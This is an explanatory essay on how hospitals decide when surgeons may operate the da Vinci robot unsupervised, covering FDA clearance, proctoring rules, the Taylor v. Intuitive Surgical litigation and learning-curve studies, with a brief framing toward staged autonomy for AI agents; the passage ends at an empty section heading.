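# Supervised Operations Before Solo Robotic Surgery, and What They Suggest for Staged Autonomy of AI Agents

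## Who decides when a surgeon may operate with a robot unsupervised?

Hospitals usually require a surgeon to complete a few supervised operations with the da Vinci surgical robot before using it alone. In September 2008, a surgeon in Washington State who had completed two supervised operations performed his first unsupervised one on Fred Taylor, who suffered a torn rectal wall and lasting injuries (*Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, Justice Owens, 2017). Should AI systems that act on people's behalf also have to perform well under supervision before they may act alone, and can such a requirement remain effective when the company selling the system would gain from a weaker one?

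### The machine and its clearance

The da Vinci is a set of mechanical arms, usually three or four, that hang from a cart beside the patient. The surgeon steers them from a console, using a pair of hand controls and a magnified three-dimensional picture from a camera inside the patient. A computer scales down the surgeon's hand movements and passes them to miniature instruments, which enter the body through small incisions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, says on its page *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* that such a device is "not actually a robot", since it cannot act on a patient unless a person is directly controlling it. The independence at issue in the operating room is therefore the surgeon's, not the machine's.

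Intuitive Surgical, a Californian company, makes the da Vinci and is the vendor referred to below. Its *2025 Corporate Impact Report* lists more than 3.2 million procedures on the company's systems that year (including those on its separate lung-biopsy machine), over 12,000 installed systems and more than 101,000 surgeons trained on the da Vinci. The newest model costs $1.8 million to $2.5 million, according to the American College of Surgeons, though manufacturers now also let hospitals pay per use. A hospital that has spent that much presumably wants surgeons using the machine fairly soon, and the hospital also decides when they are ready.

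Experienced surgeons still have to learn to use the robot. Croghan, Fleming and colleagues' 2025 survey about robotic surgery in Ireland, *A national cross-sectional analysis of stakeholder views regarding the practice and governance*, cites earlier evidence that skill in laparoscopy (keyhole surgery with hand-held instruments) does not carry over directly to a robot. An expert urologist at the Taylor trial called the da Vinci robot one of the "most complex medical devices" that surgeons use.

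The FDA let Intuitive sell the da Vinci in 2000 through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker of a moderate-risk device argues that it is "substantially equivalent" to something already on the market. If the FDA agrees, the maker can sell the device without the clinical trials that a new drug would need. *Regulatory Reticence and Medical Devices*, from the National Center for Health Research, criticizes the route for letting through complicated devices on thin evidence. The route matters for surgical training because the FDA "cannot require training programs as a condition of clearance" for these devices, according to an agency spokeswoman quoted by Roni Caryn Rabin in the March 2013 New York Times article *Salesmen in the surgical suite*.

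Before clearing the da Vinci, the FDA twice asked for more information about how surgeons would learn to use it, and Intuitive described a 70-item exam and three days of hands-on training. Rabin reported that by 2002 the company had replaced the exam with a ten-question online quiz and cut the hands-on training at its own facility to one day.

The 2013 statement seems to still hold, since the FDA does not claim on its current page that it can make 510(k) clearance depend on training. The page is ambiguous, however. The FDA lists "assuring manufacturers implement adequate training programs for both new and experienced users" among its tasks, but also says that it neither supervises nor accredits physicians' training and does not oversee training for devices legally on the market. The likeliest explanation is that the FDA looks at the training a manufacturer proposes while the device is under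 review, and afterwards leaves training to the manufacturer, the doctors and the hospitals. That would fit what happened between 2000 and 2002. The FDA clearly has no say in whether a particular surgeon is ready.

### From the course to the first solo operation

Stony Brook Medicine's *Criteria for Privileges in Robotic Surgery*, last revised in April 2019, sets out in unusual detail how an established surgeon at Stony Brook University Hospital in New York who has never used the robot can qualify to operate with it. She must already have the hospital's permission to do the same operation by conventional means. She must also watch three robotic cases in her specialty, preferably within about three months, and take a training course acceptable to the hospital's director of robotic surgery. The hospital wants the course to be close in time to her first supervised operations so that she doesn't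 forget what she learned.

Such courses generally come from the vendor. One professional guideline compared in *Robotic surgery governance structures*, a systematic review, recommends a "manufacturer-approved curriculum" of lectures, observation and laboratory work, followed by practice on cadavers or animals, before any supervised case. Intuitive's training starts with observation, online lessons and simulator exercises, then moves on to in-person training. In Intuitive's *Technology Training TR100* (2020), an agenda for European trainees, the in-person part takes one day. Trainees start the morning with exercises on a simulator and inanimate models. They then practice on tissue in a "wet lab", where they place the ports through which the instruments enter and attach the robot's arms. A surgeon who learned the machine during residency can instead ask Intuitive for an equivalency certificate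 by submitting a case log and a letter from a chief of surgery or program director.

A certificate of this kind does not give a surgeon permission to operate. Intuitive's *Response to New York Times Coverage* (2023) states that the company's training "does not convey certification, credentialing, or privileging for any medical procedures." Its *Response to recent media coverage* (2024), written after a patient lawsuit, says that the company "cannot" credential surgeons. Intuitive's standing terms limit the training to use of the machine, leave surgical technique to others, and disclaim all responsibility for credentialing. A company facing lawsuits has good reason to say this, but Intuitive is right about the formal position. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a review from July 2026, likewise describes Intuitive as training surgeons without legal authority to require certification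 before it sells a system.

Our surgeon at Stony Brook must now complete at least five proctored cases, in which she operates while a more experienced surgeon, the proctor, watches and can advise or step in. A colleague who had learned robotics in a recent residency would need three. The proctor is normally another physician at the same hospital who already operates with the robot independently. If nobody in her specialty qualifies, the director of robotic surgery can approve an outsider.

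After the fifth case, the proctor rates the surgeon on a form. She must score at least a 3 in every category rated, and the proctor can ask for more supervised operations. If satisfied, the proctor recommends her to the director, who makes a recommendation to her department. The division chief, the department's credentials committee and the chief of service make the decision.

Credentialing is a hospital's check of a surgeon's qualifications, and privileging is its grant of permission to perform named procedures there, though even insiders conflate the two terms. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) requires US hospitals to set each practitioner's surgical privileges "in accordance with the competencies of each practitioner" and to keep a roster of who may do what; the wording was the same in the February 2026 text. CMS (2004), the federal agency that runs Medicare, told state inspectors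 in a letter that a hospital's governing body must ensure that the medical staff evaluate every practitioner individually and that each has "demonstrated competencies" for the privileges granted.

The federal rule on surgical privileges doesn't specify a number of robotic cases or a test. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* identifies the lack of a universal, mandatory credentialing standard as the most significant contributor to legal risk in the field. Each hospital therefore has a firm duty but largely chooses how to carry it out. The hospital where Taylor had his operation accepted two proctored cases, while others in Washington asked for three or four. Intuitive's own lawyer told the trial court that the hospital had an "independent, nondelegable duty", one it could not hand to anyone else, to establish whether the surgeon was competent to use the da Vinci without supervision.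 Owens agreed that the duty exists, and added that a hospital needs the manufacturer's warnings about the device to design a credentialing process that keeps patients safe.

Hospitals keep checking surgeons after permitting them to operate alone. At Stony Brook, a physician appointed by the chief of service reviews at least the first five solo cases, and the director can send the surgeon back to a proctor at any point. To keep her privileges, the surgeon must perform ten robotic cases every two years, and trouble getting operating room time is not an excuse. Hospitals call the early review a focused professional practice evaluation. According to a law firm's guide, *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation Requirements*, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, requires this evaluation for every newly requested privilege.

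This later stage looks weak. Slides from the Joint Commission (2026) show that 973 of its 2,076 hospital surveys in 2025 led to at least one finding against the standards for medical staff. The standards that inspectors cited most often included those on developing a process for ongoing review of practitioners, collecting data for it and using the data. The figures cover every specialty, so they don't show that robotic programs do worse than others, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to do much better.

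### Who finds the proctor, and who pays

Stony Brook's preference for its own staff as proctors works only where a hospital already has experienced robotic surgeons. A hospital starting a program has to bring in proctors from outside, which involves the vendor again.

Intuitive's current terms treat proctors as independent contractors. The hospital or surgeon buys proctoring at listed prices, and Intuitive coordinates the arrangement, though the parties may deal with each other directly. Intuitive takes no responsibility for what the proctor does. Gillian Duncan, who heads professional education at Intuitive, has said the pool has more than 1,000 third-party surgeons and wrote that "our customers determine when surgeons are ready to be in the OR." The terms describe proctoring as something the hospital or surgeon has "independently determined" to require. This is at least a change of emphasis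 from the practice Owens described in 2017, when Intuitive's training called for two proctored operations and hospitals set their requirements separately.

Intuitive's *Da Vinci Readiness Checklist* (2023), written for American surgeons who have just finished residency or fellowship, advises them to contact their Intuitive representative, along with the hospital's surgical chief and robotics committee, "to help secure da Vinci credentialing and privileging." It lists questions to raise, such as how many proctored cases the hospital wants and whether cases from a fellowship can count toward the total. The representative will also help find and schedule a proctor. This doesn't give the company a vote, but it does bring an employee of a sales organization into the conversation about how much supervision a surgeon needs, and a new surgeon may well know that person better than anyone on the credentials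 committee.

In Britain and Ireland the financial tie is more direct. *Scaling robotic surgery* (Harji, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) reports on a focus group held in November 2022 with ten colorectal surgeons who worked as proctors, nine of them on Intuitive's machines. The manufacturers paid the proctors and chose them by criteria the study calls arbitrary. The training was not based on any formal assessment of competence. Even so, proctors were asked to "sign off" surgeons after one to five cases, sometimes by e-mail. One proctor found this "really difficult", having often watched the surgeon do only a handful of operations, each of a different kind.

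Ten volunteers in one online discussion cannot show how common any of this is, and their account doesn't settle who pays in the United States, where Intuitive's published terms have the hospital or surgeon paying. But most of them had trained more than thirty surgeons each, and on the whole they spoke well of working with industry. They were uncomfortable being asked to vouch for a surgeon's competence when they had come to teach the use of a machine. Several also thought that if a surgeon lacked the skill to finish a difficult part robotically, they should urge the surgeon to switch to open or keyhole surgery, and that completing the operation themselves was not their job.

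Croghan and colleagues surveyed 87 people involved in robotic surgery in Ireland. About four in five supported using proctors from outside the hospital, and nearly nine in ten supported using proctors from within it. One respondent wanted the proctor "selected by [the] surgeon, not by industry." That would remove the vendor's influence, but it would also let surgeons choose who assesses them.

### Counting cases and measuring skill

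A gate is a requirement that someone must meet before supervision is reduced or removed. A case-count gate requires a fixed number of supervised cases, while a proficiency gate requires a measured standard of performance, however many cases that takes. Stony Brook uses both. It requires at least five proctored operations, and uses scores on the rating form to determine whether five were enough. A case count is easy to check and schedule around, but it is also easy to haggle over, because three is not plainly a worse requirement than five. A score is harder to bargain over, provided that the person giving it can give a low one without suffering for it.

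Neither gate marks the end of a surgeon's learning. The learning curve is the number of cases a surgeon needs to reach a stated standard, so it depends on the standard. Experts at the Taylor trial testified that surgeons do not reach "confidence" with the da Vinci until they have done 150 to 250 procedures. Learning only to handle the controls safely takes far fewer. A surgeon who has just finished a handful of proctored cases is therefore still learning while operating on patients unsupervised.

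The same terms can describe AI agents, which are AI systems that not only answer questions but also take actions through software or devices, such as issuing refunds or changing the code of a running website. Staged autonomy means giving an agent more freedom, step by step, to act without review, with each step conditional on evidence.

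## Did the robot's maker press hospitals to require fewer supervised operations?

Intuitive pressed at least one hospital to require fewer. In December 2009 an Intuitive sales representative e-mailed a hospital in Billings, Montana, arguing that requiring five supervised operations before a surgeon operated solo was "on the high side" and could have "unintended consequences." Hospital officials answered that they would review the number and "most likely will decrease the five down to three." Lawyers for Fred Taylor's estate, which was suing Intuitive, gave this exchange and other internal Intuitive e-mails to the New York Times. Rabin published parts of them in March 2013, a few weeks before the trial. The main evidence that Intuitive pressed for less supervision comes from that one lawsuit, and the jury sided with Intuitive.

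### The operation on Fred Taylor

Scott Bildsten, Taylor's surgeon, was new to the robot but had 15 years of experience with open prostatectomy (removal of the prostate through a conventional incision) and had performed between 80 and 100 of these operations. Intuitive trained him and five other doctors for free, with one day of hands-on work at its facility in California. According to *Josette Taylor, Estate Of Fred E Taylor, Deceased V Intuitive Surgical Inc* (Melnick, 2015), the first of two appeal rulings in the case, he also watched more than ten robotic operations and performed two with a proctor. Bildsten testified that these two were "fairly long" but that he thought he had done "really well", and he felt encouraged to go on.

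Harrison Medical Center in Silverdale, Washington, then let him operate alone. Neither Melnick nor Owens, who wrote the second appeal ruling, mentions a rating form or a minimum score like the one at Stony Brook. Harrison therefore seems to have required only that he complete two supervised operations, no matter how long they took.

Taylor was Bildsten's third robotic patient, and a poor choice for a beginner. Intuitive advised new users to pick patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier surgery on the lower abdomen. Taylor weighed 280 pounds, had an index of about 39 and had undergone three such operations. Intuitive also advised tilting the patient steeply, head down, for a better view, but Bildsten could not do this because of Taylor's girth. Bildsten admitted that Taylor was not an optimal candidate. He had told Taylor that he was "just starting with the robotic technique."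 Taylor wanted his prostate removed rather than any other treatment, and he agreed to begin with the robot and switch to open surgery if anything looked unsafe.

The operation should have taken five hours, but the intestines kept getting in the way, and after several hours Bildsten gave up on the robot and switched to open surgery. The two appeal rulings differ on whether the patient's rectal wall was torn before or after the switch. In Melnick's account, Bildsten tore it with his finger during the open part of the operation, while in Owens's account he noticed the tear before he switched. If Melnick's account is right, the robot did not make the tear, and the case against its manufacturer looks weaker.

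Taylor spent about 15 hours in the operating room by Melnick's account, and more than 13 by Rabin's. Besides the tear, he suffered muscle breakdown and kidney failure from the long anesthesia, and brain swelling from the head-down position. He had a stroke during his 20 days in intensive care. He died in 2012, and the two sides disputed whether the operation had hastened his death.

A proctor might have prevented much of this without touching an instrument, by objecting to the choice of patient or telling Bildsten to give up on the robot sooner. This is a guess, but that possibility is why the number of supervised cases matters here. Bildsten's main error was one of judgment, and he made it as soon as he was choosing patients himself.

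### How Harrison arrived at two

The appeal court ruled for Intuitive two to one. The third judge, Worswick, dissented in part from Melnick's opinion and gave the fullest account of how Harrison had set its requirement. Three Intuitive employees sat on the steering committee that designed the hospital's credentialing rules. According to testimony, no physician at Harrison knew much about the da Vinci, and Intuitive gave the hospital information suggesting that two proctored operations were enough. Harrison then required two, and Worswick concluded that the company "had influence over Harrison's independent determinations."

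This is a judge's summary of the trial record. Worswick wrote it to show that the estate had enough evidence to put its theory before a jury, which requires much less than showing the theory to be true. Neither Melnick nor Owens mentions the committee, but neither disputes Worswick's description. It isn't implausible, because a hospital that has just bought its first robot has few people to ask about it other than the company that sold it.

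The account also doesn't quite describe pressure. Intuitive would have reason to press a hospital for fewer supervised operations only if someone there wanted more, as someone in Billings evidently did. At Harrison, if the testimony was right, nobody knew enough to object. Bildsten denied that Intuitive had ever pressured him into performing robotic surgery, but that is a separate matter from how many supervised cases the hospital asked of him.

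Intuitive's own position on the number of supervised operations is unclear. Owens wrote that the company "requires that surgeons perform two proctored surgeries" as part of its training. Melnick wrote that it requires two "or an amount set by hospital protocol," which is hardly a requirement, since a hospital could presumably set the amount at one. Worswick wrote only of information suggesting that two would be enough.

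The judges differ in the same way over a surgeon's first solo operations, after the proctor leaves. Owens wrote that Intuitive "recommends" simple cases for these operations, while Melnick wrote that it "requires" them for the first four to six, followed by a slow increase in difficulty. Both judges cite the same page of the trial record.

The choice of verb matters because Intuitive could not enforce either instruction. Once a hospital had cleared a surgeon, the company could not stop him from operating on anyone he liked. According to Melnick, Intuitive estimated that a surgeon needs 20 to 30 operations to become comfortable with the da Vinci, at least ten times the number it wanted supervised. The two figures are compatible if the surgeon learns the rest alone on easy patients. That plan depends on inexperienced surgeons choosing patients cautiously when nobody is checking, and in Taylor's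 case it failed at the first solo operation.

Intuitive cut its training course from a long exam and three days of practice to a short quiz and one day, which left surgeons even more to learn during their proctored operations. Rabin reports the cut as fact but names no document or witness for it, and dates it only as "by 2002." The FDA cleared the da Vinci for prostatectomy in 2001, so it is unclear whether the agency had seen the longer or the shorter program by then. Melnick notes in a footnote that the training program for new da Vinci operators "is not FDA approved." The agency had no power to require a training program, so the cut probably broke no rule.

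Still, an exam and two extra days at the company's facility would have given someone a chance to notice a weak trainee before he operated on a patient. Without them, it was mostly up to the proctor to notice, during two supervised operations.

### What the sales staff wrote

The e-mails that Rabin published date from December 2009 to May 2011. Taylor's operation was earlier, in September 2008, so they cannot show what Intuitive said to Harrison when the hospital set its requirement. They are evidence of how the company's sales force thought about supervision in the years just after the operation.

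They also show what the sales force was paid for. In June 2010 a clinical sales director told her team, whose pay was tied to meeting a quarterly quota of operations, to "scrub" surgeons' schedules for procedures that could be moved up a few days to count toward the quarter. In August another director wanted staff to challenge surgeons whenever they saw a conventional operation that could have been robotic: "Be unsatisfied with the thought of ending a day without a converted case." Both company documents are fairly ordinary for a sales department with a quota, and neither concerns supervision.

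A message from March 2011 shows why supervision might still be a nuisance to people paid this way. A sales representative told his team that a gynecologic surgeon in Utah, who had trained on the robot a year earlier and since stopped using it, had agreed to do the next two cases robotically. A supervised operation presumably counts toward a quota just as a solo one does, but it needs a second surgeon who is free on the right day. A busy doctor who keeps having to wait for one may go back to the old method for good. Rabin gives much the same motive, writing that Intuitive's representatives pressed for lower standards to make training easier for busy surgeons.

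In the last of the e-mails, dated May 31, 2011, a regional sales manager noted that surgeons in his area had used the robot only five times, against a goal of 36 operations by the end of June. He told his staff to get surgeons to switch upcoming cases to the robot, and not to let "proctoring or credentialing" get "in our way."

The manager's words are damaging but ambiguous. He may have wanted his staff to talk hospitals into lower requirements, or to line up proctors faster so that surgeons could meet the existing ones. Rabin does not report that any hospital changed its rules as a result, or that any surgeon skipped a supervised case.

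The Billings exchange is better evidence because the representative was writing to the hospital itself about a specific number, and the hospital began to give way. Rabin does not say what the "unintended consequences" were supposed to be. In depositions for the Taylor case, some representatives defended their dealings with surgeons by saying that surgeons have to use the robot often to keep up their skills. This is reasonable and could explain an objection to a rule that spreads a surgeon's first cases over many months. But it would be a reason to schedule the five supervised operations close together, and it doesn't show that three are enough. The hospital also only predicted that it would go down to three, and whether it did is not known.

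The lawyers who supplied the e-mails were suing Intuitive and had every reason to pick the worst ones. Intuitive had 1,371 hospital customers in the United States at the time, and five e-mails can't show how its staff dealt with most of them. But three of the five came from managers instructing their teams, so they are harder to dismiss as the actions of one overeager salesman.

According to depositions and court documents in the case, sales representatives were also often in the operating room, where they advised newly trained surgeons who were having technical trouble with the robot. They appear to have had access to operating schedules, and the company urged them to "partner" with surgical teams in choosing suitable cases. Once a surgeon had finished with a proctor, the person in the room who knew the machine best could be someone whose pay depended on the number of operations. That person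 could help with a jammed instrument, but seems less likely to advise a surgeon to stop using the robot for the day.

### What Intuitive said in its defense

Intuitive declined to comment on the lawsuit when Rabin asked, but its spokeswoman, Angela Wonson, said that hospitals decide who is qualified to operate with the robot and that the company takes no part in the decision. "We do not make recommendations," she said.

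Taken literally, Wonson's denial was wrong. The representative who wrote to Billings was plainly making a recommendation. Melnick, whose opinion favored Intuitive, noted that the company recommended to hospitals that surgeons credentialed on the da Vinci "meet basic and advanced laparoscopic requirements." That advice would have made the standard stricter, so it is hardly evidence of misconduct, but it is a recommendation about who should qualify. Wonson may have meant only that Intuitive does not recommend individual surgeons, which would be a narrower denial and easier to believe.

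Wonson also argued that the best measure of the training was how da Vinci patients fared compared with other patients. Intuitive made a similar argument in October 2023, when it responded to a later New York Times article about surgeons' training by citing more than 12 million procedures and 34,000 scientific articles. But results for all patients mostly come from surgeons well past their first few cases, so the overall figures could look excellent even if surgeons' third operations went badly. Assessing a requirement of two supervised cases would mean comparing the results of surgeons' first few solo operations with those of surgeons who had more supervision.

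The estate's lawyers tried to show the jury some data of this kind, a list of the first 233 robotic procedures at Harrison with notes on complications. They offered it to answer testimony from Sean O'Connor, the Intuitive representative who worked with Harrison, that apart from Taylor's operation the hospital's robotic program had been "very successful." The judge refused to admit the list. It did not identify the surgeons or their experience, and it included no complication rates for non-robotic surgery, so jurors could not have interpreted it. The judge instead told jurors to disregard what O'Connor had said about other incidents, and both appeal courts approved.

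That was probably fair to both sides, but it left the jurors with no evidence of how Harrison's other new robotic surgeons had done after two supervised cases. The excluded list would not have helped them much anyway, because it didn't identify who had performed each operation, so they couldn't have used it to find a surgeon's first solo cases.

Intuitive's strongest argument was that it had warned the surgeon. It cautioned in its manual against operating on morbidly obese patients, and its training covered the choice of early cases. Joel Lilly, a urologist who testified for the company, said the course taught surgeons to start with "thin patients" who had no earlier abdominal surgery. He considered Bildsten negligent. According to Rabin, Bildsten had said in a deposition that nobody warned him that a patient like Taylor was a poor candidate. But Melnick wrote that Bildsten understood he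 should operate only on thin patients while he was new to the robot, which is hard to reconcile with the deposition. Given the manual, Lilly's testimony and Bildsten's admission that Taylor was not an optimal candidate, Intuitive seems to have had the stronger case on this point.

Ten of the twelve jurors agreed that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning and training Bildsten. The verdict counts in the company's favor, but it was narrow. Before the trial, the judge had dismissed the estate's claims of a defective product, breach of warranty, breach of contract, deceptive business practices and ordinary negligence. The surgeon, his partner, their practice and the hospital had settled for undisclosed sums, according to the Associated Press in *Justices*. The remaining claim was that Intuitive had failed to give adequate warnings. The judge told the jury that the company owed those warnings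 only to the doctor, so the jurors never had to consider what Intuitive had told Harrison about the number of supervised cases.

### Whether the hospital needed a warning too

The appeals were about that instruction. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a drug or device that patients can get only through a doctor must warn the doctor rather than the patient. The doctor knows both the product and the patient, and decides what to tell the patient. Intuitive argued that it had done everything the law required by warning Bildsten.

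Melnick and one colleague accepted this in 2015. In their view, under the doctrine the warning goes to the doctor because the doctor makes the decision about the patient. Harrison had bought the machine and credentialed the surgeons, but it had made no decision about Taylor. The majority compared it to a pharmacist, who fills a prescription without owing the patient a separate warning.

Worswick thought the comparison overlooked the hospital's role. A doctor stands between the manufacturer and the patient, but the hospital buys the device directly from the manufacturer and makes its own decisions about it, including how many proctored operations to require. Worswick argued that a manufacturer that could satisfy the law by warning only the surgeon would have a reason to keep information about the dangers from the hospital.

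This seems right as a description of how the requirement works. If only the surgeon receives the warnings, the institution that is supposed to check his readiness has to depend on what he chooses to pass on. He may also be a poor judge of his own readiness, as Bildsten was.

In February 2017 the Washington Supreme Court agreed with Worswick, by six votes to three. Owens, writing for the majority, began with the state's product liability act, which refers to warnings provided "with the product." She reasoned that because the product goes to the buyer, the warnings must too. She wrote that an aircraft manufacturer doesn't give the manual only to the pilots, because the airline needs a copy too. She described the hospital as the gatekeeper between the physician and the robot, which is why its credentialing depends on those warnings.

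The Washington State Hospital Association had filed a brief on Intuitive's side, arguing that a hospital is not in the best position to decide which procedure a patient should have. Hospitals may have opposed a ruling that entitled them to more information because a hospital that has received a warning is easier to sue for ignoring it. Owens replied that hospitals already answer for the competence of their medical staff, and cited an earlier case in which the court had imposed that responsibility partly to give hospitals a financial reason to take it seriously.

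The Supreme Court also changed the test for whether a warning was adequate. The trial judge had told jurors to ask whether Intuitive had been negligent, meaning that it had failed to take reasonable care. The Supreme Court chose strict liability instead, under which a careful company can still be liable if its warnings were inadequate given how likely and how serious the harm was. All three appeal judges in 2015 had applied the negligence test because the law makes an exception for products that are valuable but "unavoidably unsafe", such as some vaccines, and Intuitive had accepted that description of the da Vinci. Owens held that they were wrong to do so, because the exception covers only products that come with proper warnings, so a court can't use it to judge the warnings themselves more leniently.

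Justice Madsen dissented from Owens's opinion, but she accepted that strict liability applied and that Intuitive had owed Harrison a warning. She argued that the duty was owed to Harrison, so Harrison could sue over it but Taylor's widow could not. The widow had already settled her own claim about Bildsten's credentialing.

This position is tidy as legal doctrine, but it would have made the duty weak in practice, because a hospital has little wish to sue a supplier over rules it adopted with the supplier's help. Harrison doesn't seem to have been unhappy with Intuitive, either. According to O'Connor's testimony in April 2013, the hospital had bought more of the company's technology in December 2012 and was discussing another purchase. If the hospital alone could enforce the duty, a patient injured by a badly informed credentialing decision would have to rely on one of Intuitive's customers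 to complain.

Miller, an appellate lawyer in Seattle, called the majority's ruling a "significant and unwarranted expansion" of the law in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn* (2017). In a supplemental brief quoted by The Robot Report, Intuitive protested that the court had overlooked evidence that the company gave the user manual, including the warnings Bildsten disregarded, to Harrison as well as to him.

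If that is so, the company may have met much of its new duty before the court announced it. But the warnings at issue covered which patients to avoid and how to position patients during surgery. They would have helped Harrison decide what sort of cases a new surgeon should take on, but not how long surgeons remain inexperienced, which is what a hospital most needs to know when choosing between two supervised cases and five.

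The ruling required Intuitive to warn hospitals in Washington about the machine's dangers. Provided those warnings were adequate, the ruling did not stop the company's employees from sitting on a hospital's credentialing committee or suggesting how many supervised operations to require.

The court threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial. Intuitive would have had a good chance of winning again, because Owens had approved an instruction that let jurors treat Bildsten's negligence as a superseding cause, meaning an independent failure serious enough to relieve Intuitive of liability. She also wrote that he had been negligent "despite being given very specific warnings." It is unclear whether the second trial took place or how the case ended.

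### Were two supervised operations too few?

No court decided whether Intuitive pressed hospitals to require fewer supervised operations. The estate argued before the trial judge that Intuitive had a duty to train surgeons as well as warn them, but it did not raise the point in the Supreme Court, and Owens set it aside in a footnote. The jury considered whether the company had adequately instructed Bildsten. But jurors could find that it had because it told him which patients to avoid, without deciding whether Harrison should have let him operate alone so soon.

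The expert evidence didn't settle it either. Experts testified that a surgeon needs 150 to 250 operations to become confident, but they weren't proposing that a proctor attend all of them, which no hospital could easily arrange. Their figures show that Bildsten was still a novice in September 2008. Harrison had to decide when a novice could safely operate on an easy patient without supervision, and the figures don't establish that.

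Tacoma General Hospital required three proctored operations at the time, and Swedish Medical Center required four. Taylor's operation was Bildsten's third with the robot, so under either rule a proctor would have been in the room. The extra one or two supervised cases might have taught Bildsten to turn down patients like Taylor. If they had not, a higher requirement would only have moved the danger to his fourth or fifth patient.

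## How many supervised operations do surgeons need, and how many do hospitals require?

Surgeons need about 10 to 250 robotic prostate removals to learn the operation when researchers measure only operating time, and far more by stricter measures. US hospitals require about three supervised operations on average. This gap alone doesn't show that hospitals require too few, because a hospital only has to decide when a surgeon is safe, and she can be safe long before she stops improving. Evidence on how many operations a surgeon needs to become safe is limited.

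### Why the estimates for prostate removal differ so much

The range of 10 to 250 comes from Chahal, Aydin and colleagues, who reviewed 97 studies in *The learning curves of major laparoscopic and robotic procedures in urology* (2023). They say the learning curve ends when inexperience stops affecting the results, but researchers have to choose which results to measure and how good they must be. Some count operations until the surgeon can finish in three or four hours. Others count until the results stop improving, or until they match those of open surgery.

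Three of the studies show how much these choices matter. Each followed a single surgeon with experience of open prostatectomy. Hashimoto and colleagues followed a surgeon in Japan through 200 robotic operations and counted how many it took to get "acceptable" results. Doumerc and colleagues studied 212 operations by a surgeon in Australia, with three hours as the standard for operating time. Good and colleagues looked for a plateau on every measure in 531 operations by a British surgeon. One of the measures is the positive margin, meaning cancer cells at the cut edge of the removed prostate, a sign that the surgeon may have left some cancer behind. The table gives the number of operations each surgeon needed, according to Chahal and colleagues.

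| Measure | Hashimoto | Doumerc | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating time | 25 | 110 | 250 |
| Complications | 50 | no figure | 250 |
| Positive margins | 50 | 140 to 170 | 300 |
| Continence | 100 | 200 | 100 |

Even the order in which the measures level off varies. Continence was last for the surgeons in Japan and Australia, but for the British surgeon it leveled off 150 cases before operating time did. Researchers use operating time more than any other measure, probably because hospitals record it anyway. A long operation can harm a patient, as Taylor's did, but most patients will care more about whether the cancer is gone and whether they can control their bladder.

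The same standard can also give very different counts. Doumerc's surgeon needed 110 operations to reach an operating time of three hours, while two surgeons in France needed about ten. The French surgeons had already done keyhole prostatectomies, which should help, but a Russian surgeon with keyhole experience needed more than 80. Differences between patients, or in when timing starts, may explain some of this variation, but Chahal and colleagues say the studies report such factors poorly.

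Short studies also tend to produce low estimates. Two of the lowest figures, 12 operations and 10 to 12, come from series of 45 and 40 patients, which are too short to show a plateau at 200 operations. In the longest single-surgeon series, an Australian surgeon who had already done more than 3,000 open prostatectomies performed 1,520 robotic ones, and the rate of positive margins in less advanced cancers kept falling until case 477. A few longer series also gave low figures for operating time, so length is only part of the explanation.

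In *Robotic assisted laparoscopic prostatectomy* (2005), Herrell and Smith reported that robotic results matched those of open surgery only after 150 or more operations, and that the surgeon felt as comfortable with the robot as with open surgery only after 250. The experts at the Taylor trial gave the same range, and may have taken it from this study. Herrell and Smith also thought that surgeons with long experience of open surgery may "set the bar" higher, because they expect the robot to equal results they spent years perfecting.

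The highest estimate comes from *Learning curve for robotic assisted laparoscopic prostatectomy* (2011), a study of 3,794 patients at several institutions. Surgeons needed at least 1,600 operations to reach acceptable margins and operating times, according to OncLive's *Robotic-Assisted Laparoscopic Radical Prostatectomy Has Steep Learning Curve* (2011). Average operating time stopped falling after 750 cases and later rose. Experienced surgeons may take on harder patients or let trainees do part of the work, so the rise presumably doesn't mean their skill declined. This is another reason to distrust operating time as a measure of skill.

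More than half of the 97 studies follow a single surgeon, so their results could reflect that person's talent. The largest study covers 744 American surgeons and 27,348 robotic prostatectomies. Operating time, hospital stay and complications all fell over a surgeon's first 100 cases, and again over the next 100. This study is probably the best guide to what a typical surgeon can expect, and it means that most surgeons do most of their learning unsupervised.

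That learning can matter a great deal to patients. Among 5,328 men whom 29 surgeons treated by keyhole surgery without a robot, the risk of the cancer returning within five years was 17% if the surgeon had done ten such operations before, 16% after 250 and 9% after 750. No proctoring rule could close this gap, because nearly all of the improvement came after the 250th case. Proctors attend a surgeon's first operations mainly to prevent disasters, such as a torn rectum in a badly chosen patient, so cancer recurrence is a poor guide to how many operations they need to supervise.

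### Learning curves for other operations

Skill with the robot seems to carry over from one operation to another. In robotic removal of kidney tumors, researchers often measure how long the surgeon cuts off the kidney's blood supply. Chahal and colleagues found learning curves of 4 to 150 cases on this measure. The surgeon who needed only four had already done 300 robotic prostatectomies and more than 100 open operations to remove kidney tumors. The figure of 150 came from a study of 457 operations at two European centers, where complications had not leveled off after 300 cases.

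Results for rectal cancer are more reassuring. *Assessing the learning curve of robot-assisted total mesorectal excision*, a 2023 study from four Dutch hospitals, followed seven surgeons through 531 operations to remove the rectum and surrounding tissue. Measured by operating time, their learning curves lasted between 12 and 35 cases. But complications and signs of incomplete cancer removal stayed within limits that the researchers had set in advance from the literature, and patients treated during the learning period did no worse than later ones.

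Long experience of an operation doesn't guarantee a safe start with the robot. *What credentials are required for robotic‐assisted surgery in reconstructive and functional urology?* (Harley, Fong and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of two surgeons who had each done 300 keyhole repairs of pelvic organ prolapse. Judged by injuries to the bladder and bowel, they still had a learning curve of 78 cases when they did the repair with the robot.

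Good teaching can shorten the learning curve. Harley and colleagues also describe a comparison of three generations of surgeons who removed part of the pancreas robotically. The first taught themselves, the second learned from the first, and the third had both mentors and a structured curriculum. The second generation's operations were about 250 minutes shorter from the first case, a head start equivalent to more than 90 operations. Complications also fell. Many of the prostate studies describe surgeons who took up the robot when few people could teach it, so a well-taught surgeon today may need fewer cases than those studies suggest.

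### What hospitals and surgical societies require

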